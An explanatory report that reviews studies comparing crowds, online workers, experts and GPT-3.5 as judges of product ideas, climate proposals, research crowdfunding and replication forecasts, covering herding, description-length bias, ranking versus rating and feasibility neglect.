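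*Crowdfunding Herding During the Post-goal Stage* found herding both before and after projects reached their funding targets, in data on 5,445 Kickstarter projects. How far a campaign exceeds its target is therefore a poor measure of how much better the crowd thought it was.

When people can see earlier choices, they may do best to ignore their own opinions. Suppose that backers arrive one at a time, and that each has a private hunch about whether a project is good, which is right 60% of the time. Each backer can also see what everyone before them decided. As long as the earlier decisions are nearly balanced, a sensible backer follows their own hunch. But once one side leads by two, a single contrary hunch can't outweigh the lead, so the next backer joins the majority whatever they privately think. Everyone after them is in the same position. Economists call this an information cascade. The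 probability that the crowd settles on the right answer is

0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.69

or 69%, however many people join in. If 101 backers had voted without seeing one another's choices, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time. The copying crowd is only about as accurate as five people voting in private, who would be right 68% of the time.

Real backers differ from this model in ways that could improve or worsen the crowd's judgement. They can't see how many people looked at a project and left, and a creator's friends and family may pledge first out of loyalty. But early backers may also know more than the rest. *Crowdfunder's Paradox and Herding dynamics in Reward Based Crowdfunding* studied live campaigns from March and April 2025 and found that informed backers in the early phase relied on visible signs of quality, such as updates, comments and the creator's experience.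 If later backers copy well-informed ones, the crowd can choose well, but its choice then reflects the judgement of a small early group.

Kickstarter backers therefore share many of their errors, so under the pooling formula their combined judgment is far less reliable than the size of the crowd suggests. A single campaign also can't show how reliable they are, because each project ran only once, and a different first backer might have changed the result. A funder that wants the statistical benefit of a large crowd has to collect the scores privately, as the researchers in the next case did.

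### Household products and the people who buy them

Quirky was a company that developed household products from ideas submitted by the public. Each week it received more than 100 ideas, described in words or pictures, and chose the best for development. It sold the products in its online store, mostly for less than $150. The original submissions and the store's sales were both public, so researchers could ask whether people who saw only the original description could tell which products would sell.

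Kornish and Ulrich (2014), in *The Importance of the Raw Idea in Innovation*, studied 160 of these products. The original ideas might not have predicted sales, because a product can change a great deal during design and a company may be able to sell a mediocre one with enough advertising. The researchers showed the ideas to an online panel of consumers and to experts in marketing and developing consumer products. According to Bettencourt (2017), in *Does the Raw Idea in Innovation Really Matter?*, none of the judges already knew Quirky's products. Consumers saw no price and rated whether they would buy the product on a five-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely". Experts used a ten-point scale to estimate how many units it would sell.

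The consumers' average ratings predicted sales. An idea rated one standard deviation higher than another sold 51% faster. If this relationship holds across the whole range, an idea one standard deviation above average sells about 2.3 times as fast as one that is one standard deviation below.

That is commercially important, but it doesn't mean that consumers could accurately forecast how individual products would do. Sales differ enormously between products. For example, if a product one standard deviation above average in sales, on a logarithmic scale, sells 4.5 times as much as a typical one, the correlation between consumer ratings and sales would be about 0.27. A company that develops dozens of ideas can profit from a correlation of that size, even though many of them will fail.

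Kornish and Ulrich also asked consumers to rate the final designs. Ratings of the raw ideas predicted the design ratings better than the design ratings predicted sales. Much of an idea's appeal therefore seems to have survived the design process, with more of the uncertainty lying between people liking a product and buying it.

### Why the consumers beat the experts

Kornish and Ulrich conclude that consumer panels are better than expert ratings for finding good ideas, but accounts differ on how much better. While the study was under way, Kornish told Shari Morwood, who runs innovation workshops, that the experts had disagreed with one another and that their ratings did not predict success. Bettencourt writes in a digest of the published article that expert ratings did predict sales, though less well than consumer ratings, and that they were poor predictors of other market outcomes, such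 as units sold. The digest is probably the safer guide to the final results because it describes the finished work.

Part of the gap between consumers and experts may come from the number of judges, since about 100 consumers rated each idea but there were only seven experts. Kornish and Ulrich found that as few as 20 consumers gave reliable predictions. If "reliable" means a pooled reliability of about 0.8, a common rule of thumb, then a single consumer has a reliability of about 0.17. The pooled reliability of 100 consumers would then be 0.95, and that of seven experts would be 0.58 if each expert were no more consistent than a consumer.

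With those reliabilities, the correlation with sales can be at most 0.98 for the consumers and 0.76 for the experts. Even if the two groups understood the market equally well, the experts' correlation would be only about 78% of the consumers'. If the consumers' correlation were the illustrative 0.27, the experts' would be 0.21, and a study of 160 products could easily produce a gap of that size by chance.

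If Bettencourt's version is right, the number of judges could therefore account for most of the consumers' advantage. It could not easily explain the result Kornish described to Morwood, in which the experts' ratings had no predictive value. A researcher could check this by repeatedly drawing seven consumers at random from the panel and seeing how often their average rating predicted better than that of the seven experts. If it usually did, the advantage would come from who the consumers were rather than how many there were.

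There is good reason to expect some advantage of that kind. The consumers only had to say whether they would buy the product, without forecasting anything, and a large panel's answers are a small sample of the market. If 30 of 100 people say they would buy a bottle opener, the share of similar people who would say the same is probably between 21% and 39%, even if nobody on the panel knows anything about marketing. An expert has to imagine those buyers and may imagine them wrongly. Disagreement among consumers is also useful to the researcher, because people in the market have different tastes too.

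Kornish and Ulrich asked consumers whether they would buy a product and experts to estimate its sales, so the difference in questions may have mattered as well as the difference in people. Experts asked whether they would buy it would have been answering as consumers, and consumers asked to estimate sales would have had to guess what other people would buy. Because the judges and the question changed together, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

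The sample contained only ideas that had reached Quirky's store, a small fraction of those submitted. Because of this range restriction, consumers might do even better at sorting through all the submissions, but nobody knows how the rejected ideas would have sold. Quirky had also removed ideas it did not think it could make at a reasonable price, so consumers had an easier job than a panel facing every submission would.

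### How the length of a description affects its rating

Simply describing an idea at greater length can lead consumers as a group to overrate it. In *Raw Ideas in the Fuzzy Front End*, Kornish and Jones (2021) examined nine sets of ideas for new products and services, 2,742 ideas in all, ranging from cake frosting to insurance. Longer descriptions got higher creativity ratings in every set, with an overall correlation of 0.34. Length correlated more weakly with purchase intent, at 0.14.

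One of the nine sets consisted of 100 ideas drawn at random from all submissions to Quirky. In that set, the length of an idea's description had a correlation of 0.31 with creativity but only 0.05 with purchase intent, which was not statistically different from zero. Length is therefore unlikely to explain why consumers' purchase intentions predicted Quirky's sales. It would have been a much bigger problem if Kornish and Ulrich had asked how creative each idea was.

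Better ideas may take more words to explain, so Kornish and Jones also ran experiments in which they changed the wording but kept the idea. They took 29 ideas for products for college students and wrote two longer versions of each. The first added only repetition and obvious remarks, such as that a plastic storage box with slots for shelves would be durable because it was plastic. The second added unsurprising details, such as a comfortable handle for the box. Each participant saw only one version of each idea.

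The padded versions scored 0.10 points higher for creativity than the originals, and the versions with extra details scored 0.17 points higher. The average creativity ratings of the frosting ideas had a standard deviation of about 0.55, so padding raised ratings by roughly a fifth of a standard deviation. Neither change affected whether participants would buy the product.

Description length did affect purchase intent in a more drastic experiment with another 29 ideas. Kornish and Jones cut each description to about 30 characters, enough for a name and a distinguishing feature, and also wrote versions two to nearly five times as long as the originals. Average creativity was 2.70 for the shortest versions, 3.30 for the originals and 3.47 for the longest. Purchase intent was 0.32 points higher for the longest versions than for the shortest. The shortest versions left out real information, so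 participants may have been right to rate them lower. Better evidence of bias is the difference between the originals and the longest versions, which was 0.17 points for creativity and 0.14 for purchase intent.

Kornish and Jones traced the effect of length on creativity ratings mainly to complexity. Longer descriptions take more effort to read, which makes the idea seem more complicated, and people tend to regard complicated ideas as creative. The evidence did not support their expectation that inattention was the cause. The effect was not significantly smaller among people who took longer over the task, or among those who rated ten ideas instead of 30. Asking a funder's judges to take more care would therefore probably not solve the problem.

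Adding more judges would not remove the bias towards longer descriptions, because the judges share it. Kornish and Jones instead divided 248 frosting ideas into eight groups of similar length and had each participant rate only one group. The correlation between length and creativity ratings fell from 0.31 to 0.03. A funder can do much the same by setting a narrow word limit. It can also adjust the scores statistically afterwards, although this would unfairly lower the scores of long descriptions that did contain better ideas.

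### Judges who are also the market

In both cases the crowd judged something its members might use. Mollick and Nanda say that crowdfunding can play an important role, particularly where the crowd consists of end users. Most research proposals are different. A treatment for Alzheimer's disease will work only if the hypothesis behind it is correct, however much people want it.

A simple model shows how much difference this could make. Suppose a project's eventual value is the sum of its appeal, meaning how much people would want the result, and its feasibility, meaning how likely the plan is to deliver it. Suppose also that the two are unrelated, that their variances are d and f, and that a very large non-expert panel can judge appeal perfectly and feasibility not at all. The correlation between the panel's scores and the projects' value is then

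√(d / (d + f))

If appeal accounts for half of the differences in value between projects, the correlation is 0.71. If it accounts for a tenth, the correlation is 0.32, and adding more people won't raise it. Appeal probably accounts for a large share of the differences between household products, particularly when the company has already discarded the ones it can't make. It may account for very little of the differences among ten proposals to treat the same disease, since all ten promise the result people want.

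According to the model, the consumers' success with Quirky's products is no evidence that the public would predict research results well. The model doesn't imply that experts would do so either. They have an advantage only if they can judge feasibility, and their disagreement about strong proposals suggests that they often judge it badly.

Customers' tastes may also be a poor guide to which research is new. In an earlier study, Kornish and Ulrich had people rate their students' product ideas, and the ideas that resembled many others tended to get higher ratings. Kornish told Morwood that these ideas were popular "in both generation and in rating". This makes sense for products, because an idea that occurs to many people probably meets a common need. But a research question that occurs to many people has often been answered already, and a panel that preferred familiar ideas would penalize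 novelty.

Asking the public directly which proposals are novel could introduce the opposite error, with routine proposals rated as novel. Participants in the length experiments rated ideas as more creative when the descriptions were more complicated. Someone who doesn't know a field will find most of its proposals complicated, and will struggle to tell an unusual method from an ordinary one with an unfamiliar name.

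Some research has users who can judge part of its value. Patients know whether they would wear a monitoring device all day, and farmers know whether they would plant a seed that needs extra watering. On those questions they are the market, like Quirky's customers, so a funder has good reason to prefer their answers to a specialist's guess. Patients would still need someone else to judge whether the device's sensor will work.

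## Climate contests at MIT: specialised topics and the form of the question

Proposals for tackling climate change are harder for the public to judge than household products are, because their quality depends more on feasibility. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has collected such proposals through Climate CoLab, an online platform with more than 125,000 participants that runs contests on different parts of the problem. Individuals, charities, activists and start-ups submit proposals. In each contest, a jury of two to five policymakers, business people, investors or scientists chooses which proposals advance to the next round.

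Gimpel and colleagues used four of these contests to test whether members of the public or an AI model would make the same choices as the juries. They also tested whether outsiders do worse on more specialised topics, meaning topics that belong to one knowledge-intensive field rather than a broad area of interest. Nine researchers and five student assistants ranked six contests by specialisation, and their rankings largely agreed. Gimpel and colleagues kept the two least and two most specialised contests and took 26 proposals from each, some that the jury had sent to the semi-final and some that it had rejected.

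The members of the public were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The team recruited 200 workers and removed 57 who failed attention checks or looked like bots, leaving 143. Each worker earned $3.60 for judging six proposals from one contest, and each proposal had about eight judges. Workers scored a proposal's novelty, feasibility, impact and presentation from 1 to 4, as the jury had done, and then rated on another four-point scale whether it should advance. The AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, answered the same questions 30 times for each proposal.

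### Rating and ranking

Gimpel and colleagues turned these judgements into decisions in three ways:

- Absolute rating passes a proposal if its average answer to the last question is at least 2.5, the middle of the scale.
- Computed ranking uses the same answers but sorts the proposals by their averages and passes the top ones, as many as the jury had passed.
- Direct ranking asks judges to compare proposals, and then passes the same number.

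Workers ranked proposals directly in only two of the contests, each putting their six proposals in order. GPT-3.5 could not do this properly because it favoured proposals that came early in its instructions. Instead, it compared every possible pair of proposals in a contest, and the proposals with the most wins ranked highest. It compared each pair only once, so a bias towards whichever proposal came first could still have affected the results.

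The table shows balanced accuracy against the jury. A judge who passes everything scores 50%, the same as one who guesses.

| Contest, from least to most specialised | Passed by jury | Crowd, absolute rating | Crowd, computed ranking | Crowd, direct ranking | GPT-3.5, absolute rating | GPT-3.5, computed ranking | GPT-3.5, direct ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting Attitudes and Behaviors | 14 of 26 | 79% | 77% | – | 50% | 80% | 69% |
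| Adaptation | 9 of 26 | 56% | 66% | 49% | 50% | 74% | 74% |
| Land Use | 13 of 26 | 50% | 54% | 62% | 50% | 69% | 62% |
| Energy Supply | 11 of 26 | 50% | 69% | – | 50% | 76% | 53% |

Under absolute rating, the crowd's accuracy fell from 79% in the least specialised contest to 50% in the two most specialised. The published figures imply that the crowd passed 19 of the 26 proposals on attitudes, 24 of those on adaptation, and all 26 in each of the other two contests. The jury had also rejected all nine proposals that the crowd rejected. GPT-3.5 passed all 104 proposals, even though it had been told that about half should pass.

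Ranking the proposals corrects this leniency, because a worker may be able to tell which of two energy proposals is better without knowing how good a proposal must be to deserve a semi-final place. Sorting the proposals by the same ratings raised the crowd's accuracy in the energy contest from 50% to 69%. The crowd's top 11 included seven of the jury's 11 choices, while a random 11 would include between four and five on average.

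With only 26 proposals per contest, none of the crowd's gains from ranking was statistically significant. But across all four contests, the crowd and the juries agreed on 70 of the 104 decisions under computed ranking, up from 56 under absolute rating. Choosing the same number of proposals at random would match the juries on about 54 decisions, so the crowd's computed ranking was clearly better than chance.

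Most of that success came from the two less specialised contests, land use and energy. Across both, the crowd agreed with the juries on 32 of 52 decisions, compared with about 26 expected from a lottery, a difference that could be luck. GPT-3.5 agreed on 38, which is much less likely to be luck, though the difference between GPT-3.5 and the crowd could be due to chance.

Gimpel and colleagues expected direct ranking to help the crowd more than computed ranking. Direct ranking did worse in the adaptation contest and better in the land-use contest, and neither difference was significant. One possible reason it showed no clear advantage is that a proposal's rank among six depends on the other five the worker sees, so a decent proposal can come last in a strong set.

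### What specialisation changed

Gimpel and colleagues conclude that specialisation is a key obstacle for crowds. Workers were clearly less willing to reject proposals on specialised topics. It is less clear whether they were also worse at ranking them, because the accuracies under computed ranking (77%, 66%, 54% and 69%) do not fall steadily as topics become more specialised. Each contest also had its own jury, so the low figure for land use may reflect an inconsistent jury rather than a difficult subject.

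Gimpel and colleagues estimated how much a one-point higher score on each criterion multiplied the odds that a judge would vote to advance a proposal. For the crowd, the multiplier for presentation rose with specialisation, from 3.9 in the attitudes contest to 5.3, 8.4 and 11.5 in the energy contest. For the juries, it stayed between 3.0 and 3.7. Workers who could not assess a plan seem to have relied on whether its description was clear, persuasive and appealing, which is a surface cue like the length of the text. Part of the pattern may instead arise because workers who already liked a proposal gave its presentation a higher score.

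Presentation also swayed jurors. Across the four contests, its multiplier for them was 4.2, compared with 3.5 for novelty, 3.1 for impact and 2.6 for feasibility. The crowd and jury may therefore agree partly because both like good writing.

### How much agreement a small jury allows

The ranking procedures had an advantage over absolute rating because Gimpel and colleagues gave them the number of proposals the jury had passed. This matters little in practice, since a contest organiser usually knows roughly how many places it has. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of sorting from the effect of knowing the right number of places.

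Small juries also limit how closely any judge can match their decisions. If a single juror has a reliability between 0.2 and 0.35, as in several studies of grant reviewers, and half of the proposals advance, two separate juries of three would agree on about 64–71% of decisions. The crowd's average balanced accuracy under computed ranking was about 66%, so eight online workers matched the jury about as well as another jury might have.

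GPT-3.5 averaged about 75%, higher than one would expect from a second jury. On the same assumptions, even a perfectly consistent judge who shared the jury's idea of quality would reach only 73–79%. The juries may have been more consistent than grant reviewers, or GPT-3.5 may have been lucky in a small sample. It may also have learned some of the results in training, since the contests were held on a public website no later than 2018 and its training text ran to September 2021.

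GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so its scores are no guide to what current AI judges can do. Gimpel and colleagues expected later models to do better. GPT-3.5 cost two cents per proposal, compared with about five dollars for the crowd.

### Eliminating the worst ideas

Gimpel and colleagues found that both the crowd and GPT-3.5 judged the few very best and very worst proposals most accurately, and they recommend using such judges to remove weak proposals before experts read the rest. For that purpose, it may be better to ask judges directly which proposals are bad.

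*High-Speed Idea Filtering with the Bag of Lemons* (Klein, 2015) describes a test of this approach by Klein and Ana Cristina Bicharra Garcia. Current and former members of a university research laboratory judged 48 ideas for making the laboratory more productive. Klein and Garcia divided them into three groups of about 20. One group rated every idea from 1 to 5. Each person in the second group had ten "stars" to give to the ideas most likely to be excellent, and each person in the third had ten "lemons" to give to the ideas least likely to be excellent. All the judges could earn money by matching the verdict of an expert committee.

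Klein and Garcia measured accuracy as the chance that a group would rank an idea the committee liked above one the committee did not, so random guessing would score 50%.

| Task | Accuracy | Average time per judge |
|---|---|---|
| Give lemons to the worst ideas | 89% | 24 minutes |
| Rate every idea | 74% | 75 minutes |
| Give stars to the best ideas | 62% | 25 minutes |

Klein and Garcia attribute the result to how much a judge has to know. An excellent idea must be useful, feasible and affordable, so recognising one means checking all three, whereas one serious fault is enough to reject a bad idea. Someone who can estimate an idea's benefits but not its cost can still throw out the useless ideas and leave the unaffordable ones to somebody else. This works only if some members of the crowd can judge each criterion. The laboratory's members knew their own workplace, but in a contest on energy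 supply, perhaps nobody in the crowd can see that a technical plan will fail.

Klein and Garcia tested only one set of ideas and gave each judge ten tokens. Lukumon and Klein (2023), in *Crowd-sourced idea filtering with Bag of Lemons*, tested the method with 850 people and found that its accuracy depends on how many tokens each judge has.

Another difficulty is that voters often concentrate on a few ideas and ignore the rest. In *When Crowds Give You Lemons*, Lykourentzou, Ahmed and colleagues (2018) changed the method to show voters a wider variety of ideas. Their crowd removed half of the ideas but kept 94% of the best ones, compared with the 50% expected from removing half at random. If a funder could do as well with research proposals, it would halve its experts' reading and lose about 6% of the best proposals.

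The mix of ideas shown together may also matter. *Comparing Pineapples with Lilikois*, by Banken, Seeber and Maier, asked 66 online workers to eliminate the bad ideas from a contest for virtual-reality apps, showing them five ideas at a time. Workers who saw similar ideas together were more accurate and found the task easier than workers who saw a random mixture. However, the similar ideas were all for entertainment apps, while the random sets also included ideas for healthcare, education and other uses. Entertainment apps may simply be easier for most people to judge.

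### Trading shares and scoring separate criteria

Some companies let their staff trade shares in ideas. Each participant uses play money to buy shares in the ideas they expect to do well, and an idea's final price serves as its pooled score. Someone who knows a lot about one idea can bet heavily on it and ignore the others, whereas a simple average gives every judge the same weight.

When a multinational company in a science-based industry ran such a market for an internal competition, the results largely matched its experts' judgements. The experts were more favourable to ideas from senior employees, while traders favoured ideas whose inventors had supplied plenty of information. Traders can see the current price, so they may copy one another as Kickstarter's backers do. Trading also takes effort, and Klein lists not having to watch prices as an advantage of the lemons method. The company's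 staff were also insiders, so their agreement with its experts doesn't show how a market of outsiders would perform.

Asking about each criterion separately can show where non-experts go wrong. *HybridEval* (Mesbah, Arous and colleagues, 2023) used 281 ideas from three public challenges, on supporting people who care for relatives with dementia, helping communities financially and moving to renewable energy. Forty-nine online workers and two professional designers scored the ideas on desirability, feasibility, long-term viability and overall impression, and explained their scores. Two or three of the online workers scored each idea.

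Workers' views were close to designers' on whether people would want an idea, but not on the money and skills needed to carry it out. Workers generally gave higher scores and were keener on original ideas with no clear source of funding. The two groups often noticed the same feature and drew opposite conclusions from it. For example, if an idea already existed in another country, designers marked it down as unoriginal, while workers took its success there as a sign that it was feasible. These results roughly fit the view that outsiders judge appeal better than feasibility, so a single overall score mixes their more reliable judgements with their less reliable ones.

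Mesbah and colleagues used this pattern to correct the workers' scores. Their statistical model estimates how generous and how reliable each worker is, drawing on the text of the ideas and using a small number of expert scores as a check. It matched the experts' performance with a third of the expert ratings. Correcting for generosity addresses the problem that ranking solved in the climate contests, but it doesn't supply knowledge that the workers lack.

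*Can the Crowd Substitute Experts in Evaluation of Creative Ideas?* (Goerzen and Kundisch, 2016) compared experts with voters on an online platform, using 80 business models that students had invented in a classroom experiment. It concluded that the crowd could not judge them as well as the experts. Each judge scored every idea separately on an absolute scale, the method under which the climate crowd looked worst. The voters may have done poorly because business models are hard to judge, because of the form of the question, or both.

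### Ideas that companies later adopted

Agreement with a jury is only a proxy for a good outcome. A company's later decision to adopt an idea is a somewhat better test, because it follows more thought and often some development work.

Mendeley, which makes software for organising academic references, lets users suggest improvements and gives each user ten votes to distribute among the suggestions. Hoornaert, Ballings and colleagues, in *Identifying New Product Ideas*, studied 7,046 suggestions, of which the company had adopted 630 and declined the rest. They trained several statistical models to predict the company's decisions. The models ranked an adopted suggestion above a declined one 61–63% of the time when they used the suggestion's text and the contributor's record, and 74–91% of the time when they also used votes and comments. Votes were the most useful single piece of information.

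Ranking the suggestions by votes alone was right only 56% of the time, and by comments alone 64%. Hoornaert and colleagues attribute the better models' advantage to complex relationships that those models could detect. Another possible reason is that the models used votes and comments per day up to the company's decision. The company took an average of 1,142 days to decline a suggestion, while the published averages imply only about 350 days to adopt one. At those averages, a declined suggestion with ten votes would have 0.009 votes a day, and an adopted one with ten votes would have 0.029. The models may therefore have learned partly from how long the company took to decide, which nobody could know in advance.

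Even if the votes predict adoption, users may have caused it by voting rather than foreseen it. Mendeley's staff could see the votes, and one employee wrote that the company had merged duplicate suggestions to raise their priority. Adoption was also the company's choice, so it doesn't show that a change improved the software.

Two contests run by a German car manufacturer allow a cleaner comparison, because experts and the public judged the same ideas. The contests, held online in 2010, were on the future of mobility and on car interiors, and produced 869 ideas. Ten company experts rated all of them, and 377 members of the public clicked "like" or "dislike". *Distant Search, but Local Implementation?* (Wimbauer, Figge and Haeussler, 2019) counted roughly the top quarter of each group's ratings as that group's favourites. Eight years after the contests, six of the company's innovation specialists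 checked which ideas matched products or projects it had started since.

| Whose favourite | Ideas | Adopted within eight years |
|---|---|---|
| Both the experts' and the crowd's | 89 | 58% |
| Only the experts' | 151 | 40% |
| Only the crowd's | 197 | 29% |
| Neither's | 432 | 4% |

The experts and the crowd hardly agreed. They had 89 favourites in common, when two random lists of the same lengths would share about 79, and kappa was only about 0.05. But the company adopted 38% of the crowd's favourites, compared with 47% of the experts' and 21% of all the ideas. Ideas that only the crowd liked were about seven times as likely to be adopted as ideas that neither group liked, so the crowd evidently noticed something useful that the experts had missed.

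The crowd's favourite ideas were more likely than the experts' to depart from the company's strategy or to require changes to how the main parts of a car work together. Wimbauer and colleagues argue that company experts undervalue such ideas because they judge them by what the company already knows and does. If so, the crowd was useful because it did not share the experts' errors. Among the ideas the company eventually adopted, the experts had given lower scores for market potential and fit with the company to those that only the crowd had liked.

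If the company had discarded the 432 ideas that were on neither list, it would have halved the pile and kept 169 (91%) of the 186 ideas it later adopted. A longer list from the experts alone might have done as well.

The crowd may be worse at predicting adoption than its results suggest, because ideas that had been online longer had more time to collect likes and the company was also more likely to adopt them. The experts also had an advantage, because they worked for the company that decided which ideas to adopt, and their opinions in 2010 may have influenced its later projects. Wimbauer and colleagues could not trace why the company took up a particular idea, and some of the matches may be projects it would have started without the contests. They also had no sales figures, so they could not tell whether the unusual ideas that the crowd liked made better cars.

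## Members of the public judging science

Some funders let the public help choose research projects. A Danish local government has asked citizens to vote online on which medical projects to fund, and Canada's Fathom Fund has offered projects up to three dollars for every dollar they raise from the public. Scientists can also ask the public for money on Experiment.com, which works much like Kickstarter.

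In *When Citizens Judge Science*, Franzoni, Sauermann and Di Marco studied how people judge crowdfunding appeals for research. They recruited more than 2,300 members of the public on Mechanical Turk and had each of them read one of four real proposals on Experiment.com. The proposals were about finding drugs against Covid-19, whether bacterial DNA can trigger Alzheimer's disease, rabies and conflict between otters and people in Florida, and whether gay and straight people have different economic preferences, which might help explain wage gaps.

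Participants scored the proposal from 1 to 5 on its scientific merit (how far it would advance academic knowledge), the team's ability to carry it out, and its social impact (how much it would benefit society, health or the natural environment). They then said how strongly they would recommend funding it. Finally, the researchers offered them a bonus of $1 (50 cents for two of the proposals), which they could keep or give to the project, and topped up any donation. The bonus was a noticeable sum for most participants, who earned $1.80 for the whole task.

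Overall, 39% gave the bonus away. Among those who had recommended funding, 52% did.

### What people supported, and who paid

The researchers published the final version of the study in *Research Policy* in 2025. According to ESMT Berlin (2025), the business school where Sauermann works, merit and social impact had nearly equal weight in participants' funding decisions, and the team had less. In the earlier working paper, a score one standard deviation higher on either merit or impact raised the chance of a donation by about 7 percentage points, compared with 3 for the team. ESMT Berlin's *How public judgment is redirecting research priorities* (2025) reports that impact mattered more than merit when people decided whether to donate to a medical proposal, but less than merit for the social-science one.

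Actual donors seem to care little about a scientist's record. In *Crowdfunding Scientific Research*, Sauermann, Franzoni and Shafi found that scientists' earlier publications were unrelated to whether their campaigns succeeded, and that junior researchers did better than senior ones. A public panel that ignores records will therefore tend to agree less with experts, since the Dutch panellists agreed most about records.

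Income and education made little difference to whether people recommended a project, but they affected whether people donated. In the working paper, participants with household incomes above $25,000 were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to donate than those with less. People with graduate degrees were about 12 points more likely to donate than those who had not gone beyond high school. Among people with lower incomes and less education, 14.2% recommended a project as strongly as they could but kept the bonus, twice the share among people with higher incomes and more education.

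Richer people give more often, so a funder that wants to know what the whole public thinks should ask for opinions rather than money. The results don't show whether richer people prefer different projects, though. If they prefer the same ones as everyone else, crowdfunding would still have ranked the projects as the whole public would.

Participants with personal experience of a problem, such as knowing someone with Alzheimer's disease, were more likely to recommend and donate to research on it. The working paper found no reliable sign that they also expected the project to have more social impact, but the published version did. ESMT Berlin suggests that they partly overestimated the impact of topics that mattered to them. They may also know better than others how much harm the disease does. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing the project's true impact.

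These personal leanings matter less in a panel that represents the whole population, because most people have no link to any given problem. But in a panel of volunteers, people affected by one disease may turn up in large numbers and all lean the same way, which would be a shared error.

### Rating the problem instead of the project

After scoring a project's social impact, participants explained their score in their own words. About 75% of the explanations concerned the problem and the benefits of solving it, most often how many people it affects. Only 19% were related to scientific merit, and 1% to the team. Franzoni and colleagues conclude that people rating impact concentrate on how important a problem is and pay little attention to whether the project can solve it.

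The 75% somewhat overstates this, because it includes the 13% of explanations that mentioned whether the research could succeed. Even so, perhaps at most a fifth of participants considered whether the project would work. One of them pointed out that other Covid drugs were much further along and that this project might take too long.

The questionnaire may have encouraged people to leave feasibility out of their judgments. It asked about the team separately and defined merit as advancing knowledge, so no question asked directly how likely the project was to succeed.

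Ignoring feasibility can reverse the ranking of two proposals. Suppose one team wants to start looking for an Alzheimer's drug, while another wants to test an existing medicine against a rare eye disease. The figures below are invented, and the benefit per patient is the same for both treatments.

| | Alzheimer's drug | Eye treatment |
|---|---|---|
| People helped if it works | 50 million | 200,000 |
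| Chance that it works | 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 5 |
| People helped on average | 50,000 | 80,000 |

The Alzheimer's project addresses a problem 250 times as large as the eye project does, but the eye project is 400 times as likely to work, so it would help more people on average. Judges who look only at importance will wrongly put the Alzheimer's project first, however many of them are on the panel.

The participants' funding decisions also suggest that they weren't multiplying a project's importance by its chance of success. A higher impact score raised support about as much among people who rated the science or the team poorly as among people who rated both highly. If they had been multiplying, importance should have mattered less to those who expected the project to fail. This evidence is weaker than the written explanations, because scores from 1 to 5 don't show how much more important people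 think a 5 is than a 4.

One solution is for the public to judge importance and experts to judge feasibility. The Social Science Research Council, a US research organisation, did something similar after the government paused or ended many NSF-funded projects. A panel of nine citizens judged the public benefit of projects that had already passed expert review, according to SSRC's *The Economic Research Rescue Fund* (2026). This makes sense if the projects that pass are about equally likely to succeed. If their chances still differ widely, the citizens can make the same mistake as in the example.

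Franzoni and colleagues did not compare the public with expert reviewers. They also say it is unclear what could serve as a correct answer for social impact. Because each participant read only one of four proposals, the study can't show how well the public would rank a larger set.

### Predicting which studies would replicate

Researchers can measure the public's accuracy directly by asking about something with a known answer, such as whether a published finding will replicate (appear again when another team repeats the study).

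In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully* (2020), Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers asked 233 people without a PhD in psychology to predict which of 27 well-known findings would replicate. Other teams had already repeated the studies and replicated 14 of the findings. One group, which read a short description of each study's hypothesis, method and result, was right 59% of the time. Someone who expected every finding to replicate would have been right 52% of the time.

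The second group also saw how strong the original evidence was, through a short phrase such as "moderate evidence" and a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit the hypothesis with how well they fit the absence of any effect. This group was right 67% of the time. A proposal has no results yet, and so no Bayes factor, which makes the first group's 59% the better guide to how the public might do with research ideas. But even the first group knew what the original study had found.

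Singal (2019) points out in *Want to know whether a psychology study will replicate?* that participants did best on the findings they felt surest about. They gave the lowest ratings to a study in which looking at a picture of Rodin's statue *The Thinker* made people less religious, and that study had failed to replicate. They were also right to doubt that washing one's hands removes lingering concerns about a past decision. They did much worse on findings they rated in the middle of the range.

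They were also too optimistic, expecting about 75% of the findings to replicate, according to Social Science Space's *What Does It Mean If the Public is Decent at Predicting Replication?* (2020). If that share applies to the group that saw only descriptions, its 59% accuracy implies that participants predicted replication for about 83% of the findings that replicated and 67% of those that did not. They could tell the two kinds apart to some extent but were lenient with both, like the online workers who judged the climate proposals.

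Experts have done better on similar tasks. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) cites four projects in which experts traded bets on whether 103 findings would replicate, and the market prices were right 73% of the time. Two of those projects supplied the 27 findings that the public judged. A fair comparison would pool the public's answers too, because a market price pools many people's opinions, while the 59% is the average accuracy of people answering alone.

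Marcoci and colleagues compared experienced judges of social science with beginners. Both groups assessed claims from early Covid-19 papers, discussed them with others in their group and then revised their estimates. Across the 29 claims that the researchers could test properly, the beginners were right on 69% and the experienced judges on 61%, which was not a significant difference.

Neither figure is impressive, because the published results imply that 19 of the 29 claims (66%) replicated. Someone who trusted every claim would have beaten the experienced group and come within one claim of the beginners. The experienced judges' accuracy would therefore not be hard for the public to match.

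### Forecasting the results of an experiment

DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, compared how well academics and non-experts could predict the results of a single experiment. In the experiment, nearly 10,000 online workers pressed the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes, scoring a point for each pair. Each worker got one of 18 versions of the instructions, which tried to motivate workers in different ways, such as with a bonus, a comparison with other people or a donation to charity.

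The researchers then gave forecasters the average scores for three versions and asked them to predict the averages for the other 15. The forecasters were 208 academics in economics and psychology, 147 PhD students, 158 undergraduates, 160 business students and 762 online workers.

The academics were good forecasters as a group. Their average forecasts correlated with the results at 0.77 and were more accurate than 96% of the individual academics. The average forecasts were off by 93 points, about 5% of a typical score, compared with 169 points for the average individual. But full professors, highly cited academics and those who had published on the kind of motivation in question were no more accurate than others.

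The academics also predicted the size of the scores better than the undergraduates, business students and online workers did. Many online workers guessed far too low, a quarter of them by at least 200 points on average. This may be partly because the sliders for entering forecasts started at the left.

But the academics' advantage disappeared when DellaVigna and Pope looked only at how people ranked the 15 versions. An individual's ranking correlated with the true one at about 0.4 in both groups. Pooling the rankings raised the correlation to 0.83 for the academics and 0.95 for the online workers. The workers' larger numbers don't explain their lead, since random samples of 208 workers, the same number as the academics, still averaged 0.94.

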